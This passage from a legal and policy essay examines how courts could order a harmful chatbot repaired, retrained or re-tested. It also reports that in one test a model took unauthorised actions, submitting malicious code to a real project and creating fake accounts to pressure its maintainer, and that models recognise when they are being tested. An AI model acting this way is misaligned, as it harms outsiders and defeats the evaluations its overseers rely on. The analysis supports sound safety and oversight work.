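- Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained "unlearned" models on some of the forgotten facts. The models also recovered other facts that were not in the new training, reaching 88% of their original accuracy.
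- Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, only compressed the models, as many people do to run them on cheaper computers. On average, the models kept 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% after it.

More durable unlearning methods require more computing. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes training a partly randomised copy of the model to imitate the unlearned one. The resulting model resisted relearning about as well as one retrained without the unwanted data, and used 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining took.

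How long unlearning lasts matters most for open-weight models, since users of a hosted chatbot can't compress or retrain the weights. Unlearning still suits the chatbot poorly, because it works best on identifiable knowledge, such as a private document or instructions for making a weapon, while the chatbot's fault is a tendency to go along with a person in danger. The developer also may not want it to forget what self-harm is.

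**Retraining from an earlier version.** The developer goes back to a saved copy from before the fault appeared and repeats the later training without whatever caused it. Sometimes restoring the old version is enough, as when OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025. The rollback took about a day. The company later said that the faulty update had given weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, which probably weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

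Going back to an earlier version works only if that version is free of the fault. It also loses any improvements made since, including those in safety. The developer has to be careful about the new training data too, because data generated by the faulty model can pass on the fault. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it generate lists of numbers with no visible connection to owls. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those lists. That copy named owls as its favourite animal 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect did not appear when the two models had different starting points, so the danger is mainly in using the faulty model's output to retrain an earlier version of the same model.

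**Retraining from scratch** replaces every weight. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $4 million to $6 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. Estimates for larger models released in 2023 and 2024 exceed $100 million.

Retraining a model from scratch helps only if the developer changes the data or the training method. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about biological threats from the data before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models stayed ignorant of the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on it, far longer than models treated with ordinary unlearning methods. Filtering increased the computation by less than 1%. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

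### Software fixes on the road

Car regulators have more experience with software repairs than AI regulators do. In the United States, a recall often means the manufacturer sends a free software update while owners keep driving. Two of these recalls show that a problem can continue after its repair is recorded as complete.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because of Autosteer, a feature that keeps a car in its lane but requires the driver to pay attention. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, had concluded that the feature didn't do enough to stop drivers from misusing it. The regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which misuse seemed to have played a part. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to an update that would add more prominent warnings and extra checks, and suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly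 failed to pay attention.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. The agency had identified 20 crashes involving updated cars, and its first tests of updated cars raised concerns. Part of the remedy also required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. More than a year later, the agency had not announced a conclusion.

Twenty crashes among two million cars don't prove that the update failed. To judge whether it had, NHTSA would need crashes per mile with Autosteer on, before and after the update. The recall specified warnings and checks but set no acceptable level of misuse or crashes afterwards, so Tesla could deliver everything it had promised without NHTSA knowing whether drivers were any safer.

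Waymo's recall concerned a failure that is easier to define. Its driverless taxis sometimes passed school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after one of the taxis drove around a bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 violations by late November. It said at least five happened that month, after Waymo had told the district about software changes.

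Waymo had installed the new software by November 17 and formally recalled just over 3,000 vehicles in December. The Austin district continued to report violations, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

In one incident that month, according to the board's preliminary findings, a Waymo vehicle stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Changing the driving software alone would not have fixed the cause, so Waymo could have complied with an order only to retrain its driving model and still passed that bus. An order that its cars must not pass stopped school buses would have covered the remote worker's mistake.

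Austin's school district could also count Waymo's violations without relying on the company, because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. By contrast, nobody outside the developer can routinely see what a chatbot tells people in private.

### Naming a method or naming a result

For the chatbot, the judge should specify the result the developer must achieve. An order to "retrain the model" would allow a day of fine-tuning that changed very little, or force the developer to spend millions of dollars when a cheaper repair would have worked better. Specifying the result also lets the developer combine repairs, such as adding a classifier this week and fine-tuning the model next month.

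The order could set a ceiling on how often the chatbot encourages self-harm in long conversations, and a deadline for meeting it. The ceiling can't be zero, for the same reason that no state can promise never to repeat a mistake. The judge also needs a reliable way to measure the rate, which is the purpose of a re-test.

If the order set only a single numerical ceiling, the developer could easily meet it without properly repairing the model. It could make the chatbot refuse too much, so the order should also cap refusals of harmless conversations. It could protect its own app and neglect the API, so the ceiling should apply wherever the developer offers the model. The order should also continue to apply after updates and to successor models. For an open-weight model, a repair that relied on an outside classifier shouldn't count, since users can switch the classifier off.

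An order should specify a method when the victim is owed that particular method. If a company trained a model on photos it had no right to use, lowering the model's error rate does not help the people in the photos. They can reasonably ask the company to delete the photos, and perhaps the model too if the photos contributed much of its value.

Naming a method also makes sense in an emergency. A judge who fears another injury within days can order a helpline banner and a block on conversations about self-harm while the developer works on a lasting repair. If the developer still exceeds the ceiling after a fair chance to meet it, the judge has less reason to let the company choose the method. The judge could then require a particular repair, or order the chatbot taken offline until a repair works.

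## Orders to re-test a model before it returns

A limit on how often the chatbot may encourage self-harm is only useful if someone can check that the repaired model stays below it. Someone has to test the model before it returns and decide whether the result is good enough. Aviation regulators faced the same problem with the Boeing 737 MAX and documented each step of its return.

### From grounding to return: the Boeing 737 MAX

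Two nearly new 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to FlightGlobal (2020). In both, a faulty sensor reading led the plane's automatic flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, grounded the plane on March 13, 2019. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists what happened before it could fly again:

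1. The FAA worked with Boeing, airlines, foreign regulators and independent panels to diagnose the problem. They identified seven safety issues that had played a role in the crashes.
2. Boeing submitted new software that used two flight control computers at the same time. The FAA tested how it coped with failures, finishing the first round in November 2019 and the last in August 2020. It also audited Boeing's development process to check that the safety requirements had made it into the code.
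3. In December 2019, crews from four airlines took part in tests of how much work the changes demanded of pilots.
4. In the week of June 29, 2020, the FAA and Boeing flew the certification flight test.
5. Regulators from the United States, Brazil, Canada and Europe tried out the proposed training on pilots with different levels of experience. They finished in September 2020.
6. Boeing submitted its final design documents in October. The FAA found that the design met the regulations and approved it on November 17.
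7. On November 18, 2020, the FAA lifted the grounding order.

The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) lifted the grounding, but planes already registered in the United States still needed the corrections "before further flight", and airlines also had to train their pilots and carry out maintenance. The FAA inspected, in person, every plane built during the grounding before certifying it.

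### What AI lacks

The FAA already had the power to decide which aircraft could fly, but no US agency has that power over chatbots. Perez notes that a June 2026 executive order on advanced AI expressly does not authorise compulsory approval of new models. A court could set conditions for the return of one model, but unlike the FAA, it has no test pilots or engineers of its own.

The FAA also had a fixed standard. Its regulations already covered how an aircraft must cope with failures and how much it may demand of its crew. No equivalent rule covers how a chatbot must respond to someone in crisis. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system. None fully specifies when a stopped system may restart.

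Finally, the FAA could identify every aircraft. A hosted model is easy to find, but it doesn't stay the same for long. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its launch. Copies of an open-weight model are even harder to identify, since nobody keeps a register of them.

The FAA's auditors could trace a safety requirement into the plane's software, but nobody can read a language model's weights and find the part that determines its reply to a suicidal user. The decision to let a model return therefore depends almost entirely on tests of its behaviour.

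Even with these advantages, certification can go wrong. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX before the crashes. Before the plane returned to service, the agency appointed a board of experts who had not worked on the original certification, including members from NASA and the Air Force. Flying magazine reports that victims' families still criticised the review and the FAA's alleged closeness to Boeing.

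The grounding lasted 20 months, long enough for a leading AI model to become obsolete. Claude Fable 5 came back in 19 days, but the government had not set a standard in advance for its return.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester runs n conversations with the repaired chatbot and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can look for the highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

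**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Any model with a failure rate above 3/n would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound.

After 10,000 test conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If the product handles 100 million conversations a day (an assumed figure), that allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The real number may be much lower, or zero, but the test is too small to show that. To support a limit of one failure a day, the tester would need 300 million conversations without a failure, which is three days of the product's traffic.

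The tester needs far fewer conversations if it tests only those where the failure could happen. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a risk of self-harm, only 100,000 a day carry that risk. Then 300,000 such conversations without a failure are enough to support the limit of one failure a day. This works only if the tester can recognise the risky conversations, and the sample may miss people who never mention self-harm directly.

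The bound also depends on assumptions that are easy to break. The trials have to be independent, and 100 rewordings of each of 100 conversations don't amount to 10,000 independent trials. The grader, which is often another language model, has to catch every failure. If it misses one failure in five, the upper bound rises by a quarter.

Most importantly, the test conversations have to be a random sample of real use. Suppose 1% of risky conversations go on for hours, and the chatbot fails in a tenth of those but never in the short ones. It then fails in one risky conversation in 1,000. A test of only short conversations would never find a failure, and the calculated bound would keep falling towards zero as the tester ran more of them.

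The obvious improvement is to test on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI did this. OpenAI took conversations users had with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

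For types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, though, the method was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. It did better where rates really changed, and those are the cases that matter after a repair.

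Its estimates of how often each failure would happen were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but one was about 21 times too low. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would pretend to search the web, while using its browser as a calculator, in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The real figure was 35.2. They trace most of this error to differences between the test set-up and the live product. With an error of that size, a re-test could pass a chatbot whose real failure rate is many times its ceiling.

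### Failures that tests have missed

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025 had generally looked good in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement, but none of its release tests measured it. The company trusted the favourable results and released the update to ChatGPT, which 500 million people then used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

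The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday ordinary use had made clear a problem that weeks of preparation had missed. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version of the model on Monday.

The trial with users may have been worse than no test, because people often like a chatbot that agrees with them. If a court accepted user satisfaction as evidence, it might reward the fault that injured the man. OpenAI also suspects that the problem came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. A re-test should therefore use the exact version that the developer plans to release.

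A model can also pass a test on one try and fail it on the next. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four similar questions. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all versions of a question.

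These numbers don't transfer directly to the chatbot, because the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already failed, and most of the wrong answers involved pictures. But someone who returns to a chatbot every evening gives it many chances to fail. Suppose it responds safely in 99% of conversations about self-harm. Over 50 such conversations, the chance of at least one unsafe response is about 40%, if the conversations are independent.

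### Models that recognise a test

Tests also become less reliable when the model can tell it is being tested. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. The institute had left internet access on and switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) notes that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

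The institute then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, report how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
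| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's later models look much safer than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence whether the later models are better behaved or just better at detecting the test. Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

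GPT-5.5's clean score is less reassuring because, when the model held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles rather than the harm or the limits of its task. It might attack more often where attacking is easier.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results it was getting were fabricated. It may have attacked partly because it had concluded that no real person was involved.

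The institute also replayed the original incident with extra evidence that the maintainer was a real person. Mythos 5 continued the attack even in versions where it said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm someone real. So to find out whether the chatbot is safe, a tester has to put it in the conversation and read its replies, rather than ask what it would do for a user in crisis.

Models are good at recognising ordinary tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations.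 The format often revealed that a record came from a test, for instance when a question looked like an exam. The replayed conversations were much harder to tell from real use.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, and researchers have less evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour. In the institute's replays, models that suspected an alignment test generally refrained from attacking. Li and colleagues also cite experiments by other researchers in which altering the internal signals linked to test awareness shifted safety-related behaviour. This suggests that awareness is a cause of the good behaviour, at least in the models studied.

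*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) proposes a simple measure, the Safety Validity Gap. The tester presents the same request in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real use, then subtracts one safety score from the other. If the chatbot failed in 1% of obvious tests and 4% of natural-looking ones, the gap would be three percentage points, and the 1% figure would not be valid evidence for returning the chatbot to service.

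An easier check is to compare how often a model mentions being in a test during evaluations and in live use. Beam's developer did this for its own safety tests, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A large difference suggests the tests look artificial, but the report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### A re-test order for the chatbot

Suppose the chatbot handles five million conversations a day and one in 1,000 involves a risk of self-harm, which makes 5,000 risky conversations a day. The judge wants good evidence that the repaired model will fail in no more than one of them. The order could contain these terms:

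1. A failure is any reply that encourages a user to hurt themselves, helps them do it, or withdraws earlier advice to get help while the danger continues.
2. The tester draws 15,000 risky conversations at random from recent use of the app and the API, and keeps them from the developer until the test begins. The tester also replays the injured man's conversation, with his consent, many times and in varied forms.
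3. The court appoints an independent tester, and the developer pays. The tester examines the complete product, including its system prompt and classifiers.
4. The model passes if it has no failures, and if it refuses no more than 1% of a separate set of harmless conversations.
5. For a year after the return, the tester checks 15,000 risky live conversations every month.
6. If seven or more of them contain failures in any month, the developer must stop the chatbot from handling conversations about self-harm until it passes a new test. A confirmed serious injury requires the developer to report to the court within days.

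The zero-failure pass mark follows from the 3/n rule, since 15,000 conversations without a failure support a ceiling of one in 5,000. But a model that fails at half the permitted rate would pass this test only about 22% of the time. A test of 46,000 conversations that allowed up to four failures would support the same ceiling, and the same model would pass it about half the time. A developer that believes in its repair therefore has a good reason to ask for a larger test.

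The seven-failure trigger is more lenient because it is meant to catch a clear breach. A model at half the ceiling would reach seven failures by chance in about one month in a thousand, while a model at five times the ceiling would do so in more than 99 months out of 100.

If an automatic grader wrongly flagged one safe reply in 1,000, it would report about 15 failures in a test of a model that never failed. Clinicians should therefore read every reply the grader flags, and a sample of the rest to estimate how many failures it misses.

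Replaying real conversations suits this fault, because the tester can start hours into a conversation, when the man came to harm. But the old model wrote the earlier replies in the record, and the method tests only the new model's next reply. With the new model, the conversation might already have become safer or more dangerous by that point. The tester should therefore add some complete conversations between the new model and simulated users. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates, but they were studying ordinary ChatGPT use, where a gradual slide into danger is presumably rare.

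This test set would include some of the most private things people write. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and excluded the API. An order could require the same consent and the removal of identifying details, but the sample would then leave out everyone who refused. The study-help company would also have to supply conversations from its own app, many of them from students.

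An outside tester without access to private records could use public ones. Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average estimate was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. When the method used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such estimates might help a court decide whether a developer's figures are plausible, but they are too rough to show that a model meets a ceiling of one in 5,000.

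The tester could be a public institute, a private laboratory, or evaluators already working inside the company. The developer should not be able to switch to a friendlier tester after a bad result. The FAA's independent board is a good example to follow, because its members had no earlier approval of their own to defend.

Every later update to the model needs a re-test too, including the small changes that the developer will want exempted. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, but concluded afterwards that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". A shorter test might be enough for a new line in the system prompt, as long as the monthly checks continue.

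This chatbot is relatively simple to monitor because the harm is in the words it sends. AI agents that carry out long tasks are harder to monitor, since a dangerous step may look harmless if the reasoning behind it can't be seen. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening.

### Training to the test

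A serious weakness of any fixed, published test is that a developer can train its model to pass it and change little else. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of their exam questions to the public, which helps keep the rest out of training data.

The conversations used in a court-ordered test are harder to keep secret, because when the tester sends them to a hosted model, they arrive on the developer's own computers. The tester therefore needs a fresh sample of conversations for every attempt, and the order should forbid the developer to train on the old ones until the case is over.

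An order to re-test a model should limit the number of attempts. Suppose the test allows no failures, and its sample is large enough that a model failing at exactly the maximum permitted rate has only a 5% chance of passing. If the developer could try ten times, each with a fresh sample, the chance of that model passing at least once would be about 40%. A judge could allow two attempts and require a larger sample for any after that.

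But training to a good test is also how a developer repairs a model. If the developer collects thousands of realistic conversations with people in crisis and trains the chatbot until it handles them safely, the court has what it wanted. The objection matters when the test covers only part of the danger. For example, if every training conversation uses the tidy language of a test script, the chatbot may learn to be careful only with people who write like that. Comparing its results on scripted and natural conversations would reveal this, as would drawing the final test from real use.

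Some models will still pass the re-test and then fail real users, and monitoring catches them only afterward. A chatbot with a failure rate five times the ceiling would produce about 150 failures in its first month back. The judge could reduce that to about 15 by limiting the repaired chatbot to a tenth of its users for that month. Those users would still have about 15,000 risky conversations, as many as the monthly check requires.

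## What courts can order

A judge may lack the legal power to order a re-test, even a well-designed one. In the United States, the man in the chatbot case would face several legal obstacles to getting such an order that don't apply to a claim for money. State governments can avoid some of these obstacles, and New Mexico has already won a detailed order requiring Meta to change its products.

### The threat of a second injury

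In 1976 Los Angeles police stopped Adolph Lyons because of a broken tail light. An officer put him in a chokehold, which made him pass out and damaged his larynx. Lyons sued for damages and asked for an order forbidding chokeholds unless an officer faced deadly force. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that he couldn't seek the order, though he could still claim damages. To seek the order, he had to show a real and immediate threat that the police would choke him again, and one past injury didn't show that.

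Justice Thurgood Marshall noted in dissent that at least 16 people had died since 1975 after Los Angeles police used chokeholds on them. Nobody can know in advance that the police will choke him, so under the court's rule nobody could challenge the policy. The city could keep it for as long as it was willing to pay the victims. A developer with a large budget for damages could keep a dangerous chatbot running in much the same way.

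The man in the chatbot case has a better argument than Lyons, because he used the chatbot most evenings and may well go back to it. The developer would answer that he now knows the danger and can stay away, but the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Davidson v. Kimberly-Clark* (2018). It held that a woman who said a company had wrongly labelled its wipes "flushable" could seek an order, because she wanted to buy them again and couldn't trust the label.

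If the man had died, his parents could claim damages. But because the chatbot could not injure him again, a federal court would probably refuse to consider an order to withdraw, retrain or re-test it unless they could point to a future risk, such as a younger child of theirs who also uses it. Parents who have lost a child may therefore be unable to seek such an order, even with strong evidence that the chatbot caused the death.

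The developer could also argue that the danger has passed because it has replaced the model. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a case about mercury pollution, the US Supreme Court said that a company that voluntarily stops its harmful conduct must make it "absolutely clear" that the wrong can't reasonably be expected to recur. A developer that built the new model from the old one's weights would find that hard to show without a re-test.

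*Lyons* binds only federal courts. States set their own rules on who may sue, so a state court may still hear a family that a federal court would turn away.

### Hardship and the public interest

Even a claimant who may ask for an order has no automatic right to it. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a jury had found that eBay infringed a patent on a way of selling goods online. The appeals court thought that patent holders who win should almost always get a permanent injunction. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that a claimant must show four things:

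1. He has suffered an injury that can't be repaired.
2. Money and other ordinary legal remedies are not enough.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides favours an order.
4. The order would not harm the public interest.

The man should satisfy the first two factors, since money doesn't undo a severe injury. Whether he satisfies the other two depends on which order he wants. Withdrawing the chatbot would deprive the developer of its product and take it away from several million people, some of whom it helps. A repair would be a much smaller burden on the developer, and most users would hardly notice it. A re-test would be a smaller burden still, at least if the model can stay in use during the test. A judge who applied the four factors strictly would therefore choose the mildest order that protects people like the man. Withdrawal would be justified mainly when nothing else would work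 in time.

### Terms that a company can follow

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d) requires an injunction to state its terms specifically and describe in reasonable detail what the company must do or stop doing. The judge must put that description in the order itself and can't just refer to the complaint or another document.

The rule is easy to meet when the wrong is simple, such as the use of a name that anyone can check by opening an app. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge barred OpenAI from using the name "cameo", or anything confusingly similar, for features of its video generator Sora while a trademark case continued.

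An order to "make the chatbot safe" would fail, because the developer couldn't know when it had complied. An order that caps the failure rate, defines failure and sets a sample size would have a better chance. But the judge would have to write the test into the order and couldn't just tell the developer to pass a laboratory's current benchmark, because if the laboratory later changed the benchmark, the developer's legal duty would change without a decision by the court.

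Under the same rule, an injunction binds only the parties, the people who work for them, and others who know about the order and actively help a party break it. An order against the developer therefore wouldn't normally bind the study-help company, though a change to the model behind its app would still affect it.

### Court-ordered recalls

American courts have disagreed about whether they can order a recall. After fatal accidents involving Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers, owners asked a federal court in Indiana to order one. The court dismissed the request in *In re Bridgestone/Firestone* (2001), because Congress had given the supervision of vehicle recalls to the federal road safety regulator and a court-run recall could interfere with the regulator's work.

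Three years later, a federal court in California took the opposite view in *Chamberlan v. Ford*. Car owners said a plastic engine part cracked too early, and they wanted Ford to notify owners and replace it. Ford relied on the Indiana decision, but the court didn't find it persuasive. It let the request go ahead because federal vehicle safety law didn't clearly exclude such orders under state law.

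The objection in the Indiana case has little force for chatbots. No US agency supervises chatbot recalls, so a court that ordered one would not duplicate a regulator's work. But judges may still hesitate to let one lawsuit, with evidence from two parties, determine which chatbots a whole country can use.

### Why states have an easier time

A state attorney general sues on behalf of the public and doesn't have to be a victim. When New Mexico asked a court to order changes to Facebook and Instagram, it didn't need to identify a child whom the platforms were about to injure again. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it sought "abatement, not just damages" so that the court would treat the platforms as a continuing danger.

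Public nuisance law fits this purpose. It traditionally covers harms to a whole community, such as a blocked road or a polluted river, and the usual remedy is abatement, an order to clear them up. New Mexico's statute lets "any public officer or private citizen" bring such a case in the name of the state. On its face, the statute would allow a bereaved parent to sue even if the parent does not face a second injury, although it provides for abatement and not for damages.

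Under California's Unfair Competition Law, private claimants can ask for a public injunction, which mainly protects the general public against future harm. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the state's Supreme Court held that a company can't use an arbitration clause to make customers give up this right altogether. This matters for AI products because many companies' terms of use send disputes to private arbitrators. However, the claimant must have lost money or property through the company's conduct. Someone who paid for a chatbot subscription may qualify, but a user of a free version might not.

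Anyone seeking a public injunction in federal court must also satisfy *Lyons*, which is one reason the choice of court is worth contesting. Meta moved New Mexico's case to federal court within two weeks, but the state court eventually tried it. In September 2026 a federal judge sent Florida's case against OpenAI back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

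### New Mexico v. Meta: the verdict and the fund

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, and the court split the trial in two. In the first part, which ended in March 2026, a jury decided whether Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

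In the second part, Chief District Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim without a jury. On August 6, he issued the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which found that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to hold teenagers' attention in ways that damaged their mental health, and that its algorithms recommended children's accounts to adults who might exploit them. He used a comparison from Meta's own arguments, treating the platforms as a factory whose pollution Meta had to clean up.

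Meta argued that other apps and many other problems also harm teenagers in New Mexico. Biedscheid agreed, but held that Meta was still a substantial cause. He took the other companies into account when he set the amount Meta had to pay.

Judge Biedscheid set the fund to reduce the harm at $567 million, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening. New Mexico had sought $3.7 billion. MLex's *Meta says New Mexico's $3.7bn mental health remedy exceeds court's authority* reports Meta's objection to that sum. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year plan, which Biedscheid cut to five years because a longer one would pay for harms that didn't yet exist. He also refused to make Meta build new clinics.

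The fund is closer to rehabilitation, one of the UN's five forms of reparation, than to compensation in the usual sense, because it doesn't pay injured teenagers for past losses. The orders to change the platforms are the guarantees of non-repetition.

New Mexico also won another case against Meta that is easy to confuse with this one. In October 2026 a different judge, Francis Mathew, ordered the company to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026).

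### The changes that the judge ordered

For users under 18 in New Mexico, Meta must:

- limit use of Facebook and Instagram to a combined 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day
- stop most push notifications at night and during school hours
- hide the number of "likes" on posts unless a parent agrees to show it
- prevent adults who aren't connected to them from sending them messages
- never recommend their accounts to such adults

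Many of the measures came from Meta, which had improved its protections for teenagers during the lawsuit. Biedscheid barred Meta for five years from weakening the minimum protections without the state's written agreement or the court's permission. Companies often repair a product while a case is running, and an order like this stops them from undoing the repair once public attention moves on. It also requires little new work, because the company has already made the changes.

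The order also requires Meta to "prohibit and prevent" users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its AI chatbots. Meta must also stop adults from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. At trial, Meta described at length how teenagers get around its safety tools, but expressed what Biedscheid called "exasperated surprise" that people didn't use its chatbots as instructed. He held that Meta should have expected this.

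This part of the order specifies a result and leaves the method to Meta, which could fine-tune the model, add a classifier, or close its chatbots to minors in New Mexico. But it sets no acceptable failure rate and no test for compliance. Taken literally, "prevent" means that a single flirtatious reply to a 17-year-old breaks the order, and no developer can promise that a model will never produce one. The duty also depends on knowing who is under 18, and a teenager who successfully poses as a 20-year-old would get the adult version.

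Only one of the ordered changes comes with a measurement of how well it works. Meta, which does the measuring itself, has to report what share of new child sexual abuse material it detects and raise that share by at least 5% by the end of the five years. It is unclear whether "5%" means a relative increase or percentage points, so if Meta starts at 60%, the target could be 63% or 65%.

### What the judge refused

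| Measure | Decision | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Strict age checks for the youngest users | Refused, with Meta's weaker proposals ordered instead | Federal law on children's privacy, and unfairness to Meta alone |
| Limits on infinite scroll and autoplay | Refused | Free speech, Section 230 and harm to Meta's ability to compete |
| Changes to the algorithms | Refused | Vague requests, interference with the business, free speech and Section 230 |
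| An end to encrypted messages | Refused for Facebook, though Instagram must keep them off | Few teenagers in New Mexico use Facebook |
| An independent child safety monitor | Refused | Vague standards |

The refusal in paragraph 173 matters most for AI. Biedscheid granted no relief on "the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms", even though he found that algorithmic recommendations of adults to children and children to adults caused the most significant harm from sexual exploitation. He limited who may be recommended but did not order changes to the system that chooses the recommendations.

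His first reason was that the state's requests were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He compared granting them to putting a factory into receivership to stop its pollution. A future claimant can meet this objection by asking for a defined ceiling and a test, so the refusal is more a reason to draft requests carefully than a bar to retraining orders.

The second reason is harder to avoid. The changes would have affected how Meta displays other people's posts, so they would probably have violated Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a law firm's commentary, cites the ruling as a finding that Section 230 doesn't protect a platform's design or algorithms. That is correct for liability, but Biedscheid also relied on Section 230 when he refused to order changes to the algorithms.

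Biedscheid also worried about acting against a single company. Infinite scroll and autoplay are common across the industry, but only Meta was in court, and teenagers might move to other apps if it alone had to remove these features. He thought such rules should come from a legislature or the executive. A developer in a chatbot case could make the same argument, since its rivals' models may have the same fault. Yet Biedscheid imposed the chatbot restrictions on Meta without discussing whether its rivals had them too, so he evidently didn't think the argument rules out every order.

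A federal law limits the collection of data from children under 13, even to check their age. Biedscheid called the measures he ordered "far from ideal or sufficient". Meta had told the court that it might have to withdraw its services from New Mexico if required to verify ages, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta's Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). A company under a strict order to repair a product may withdraw it instead if it decides that one state isn't worth the cost.

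### Limits in place and time

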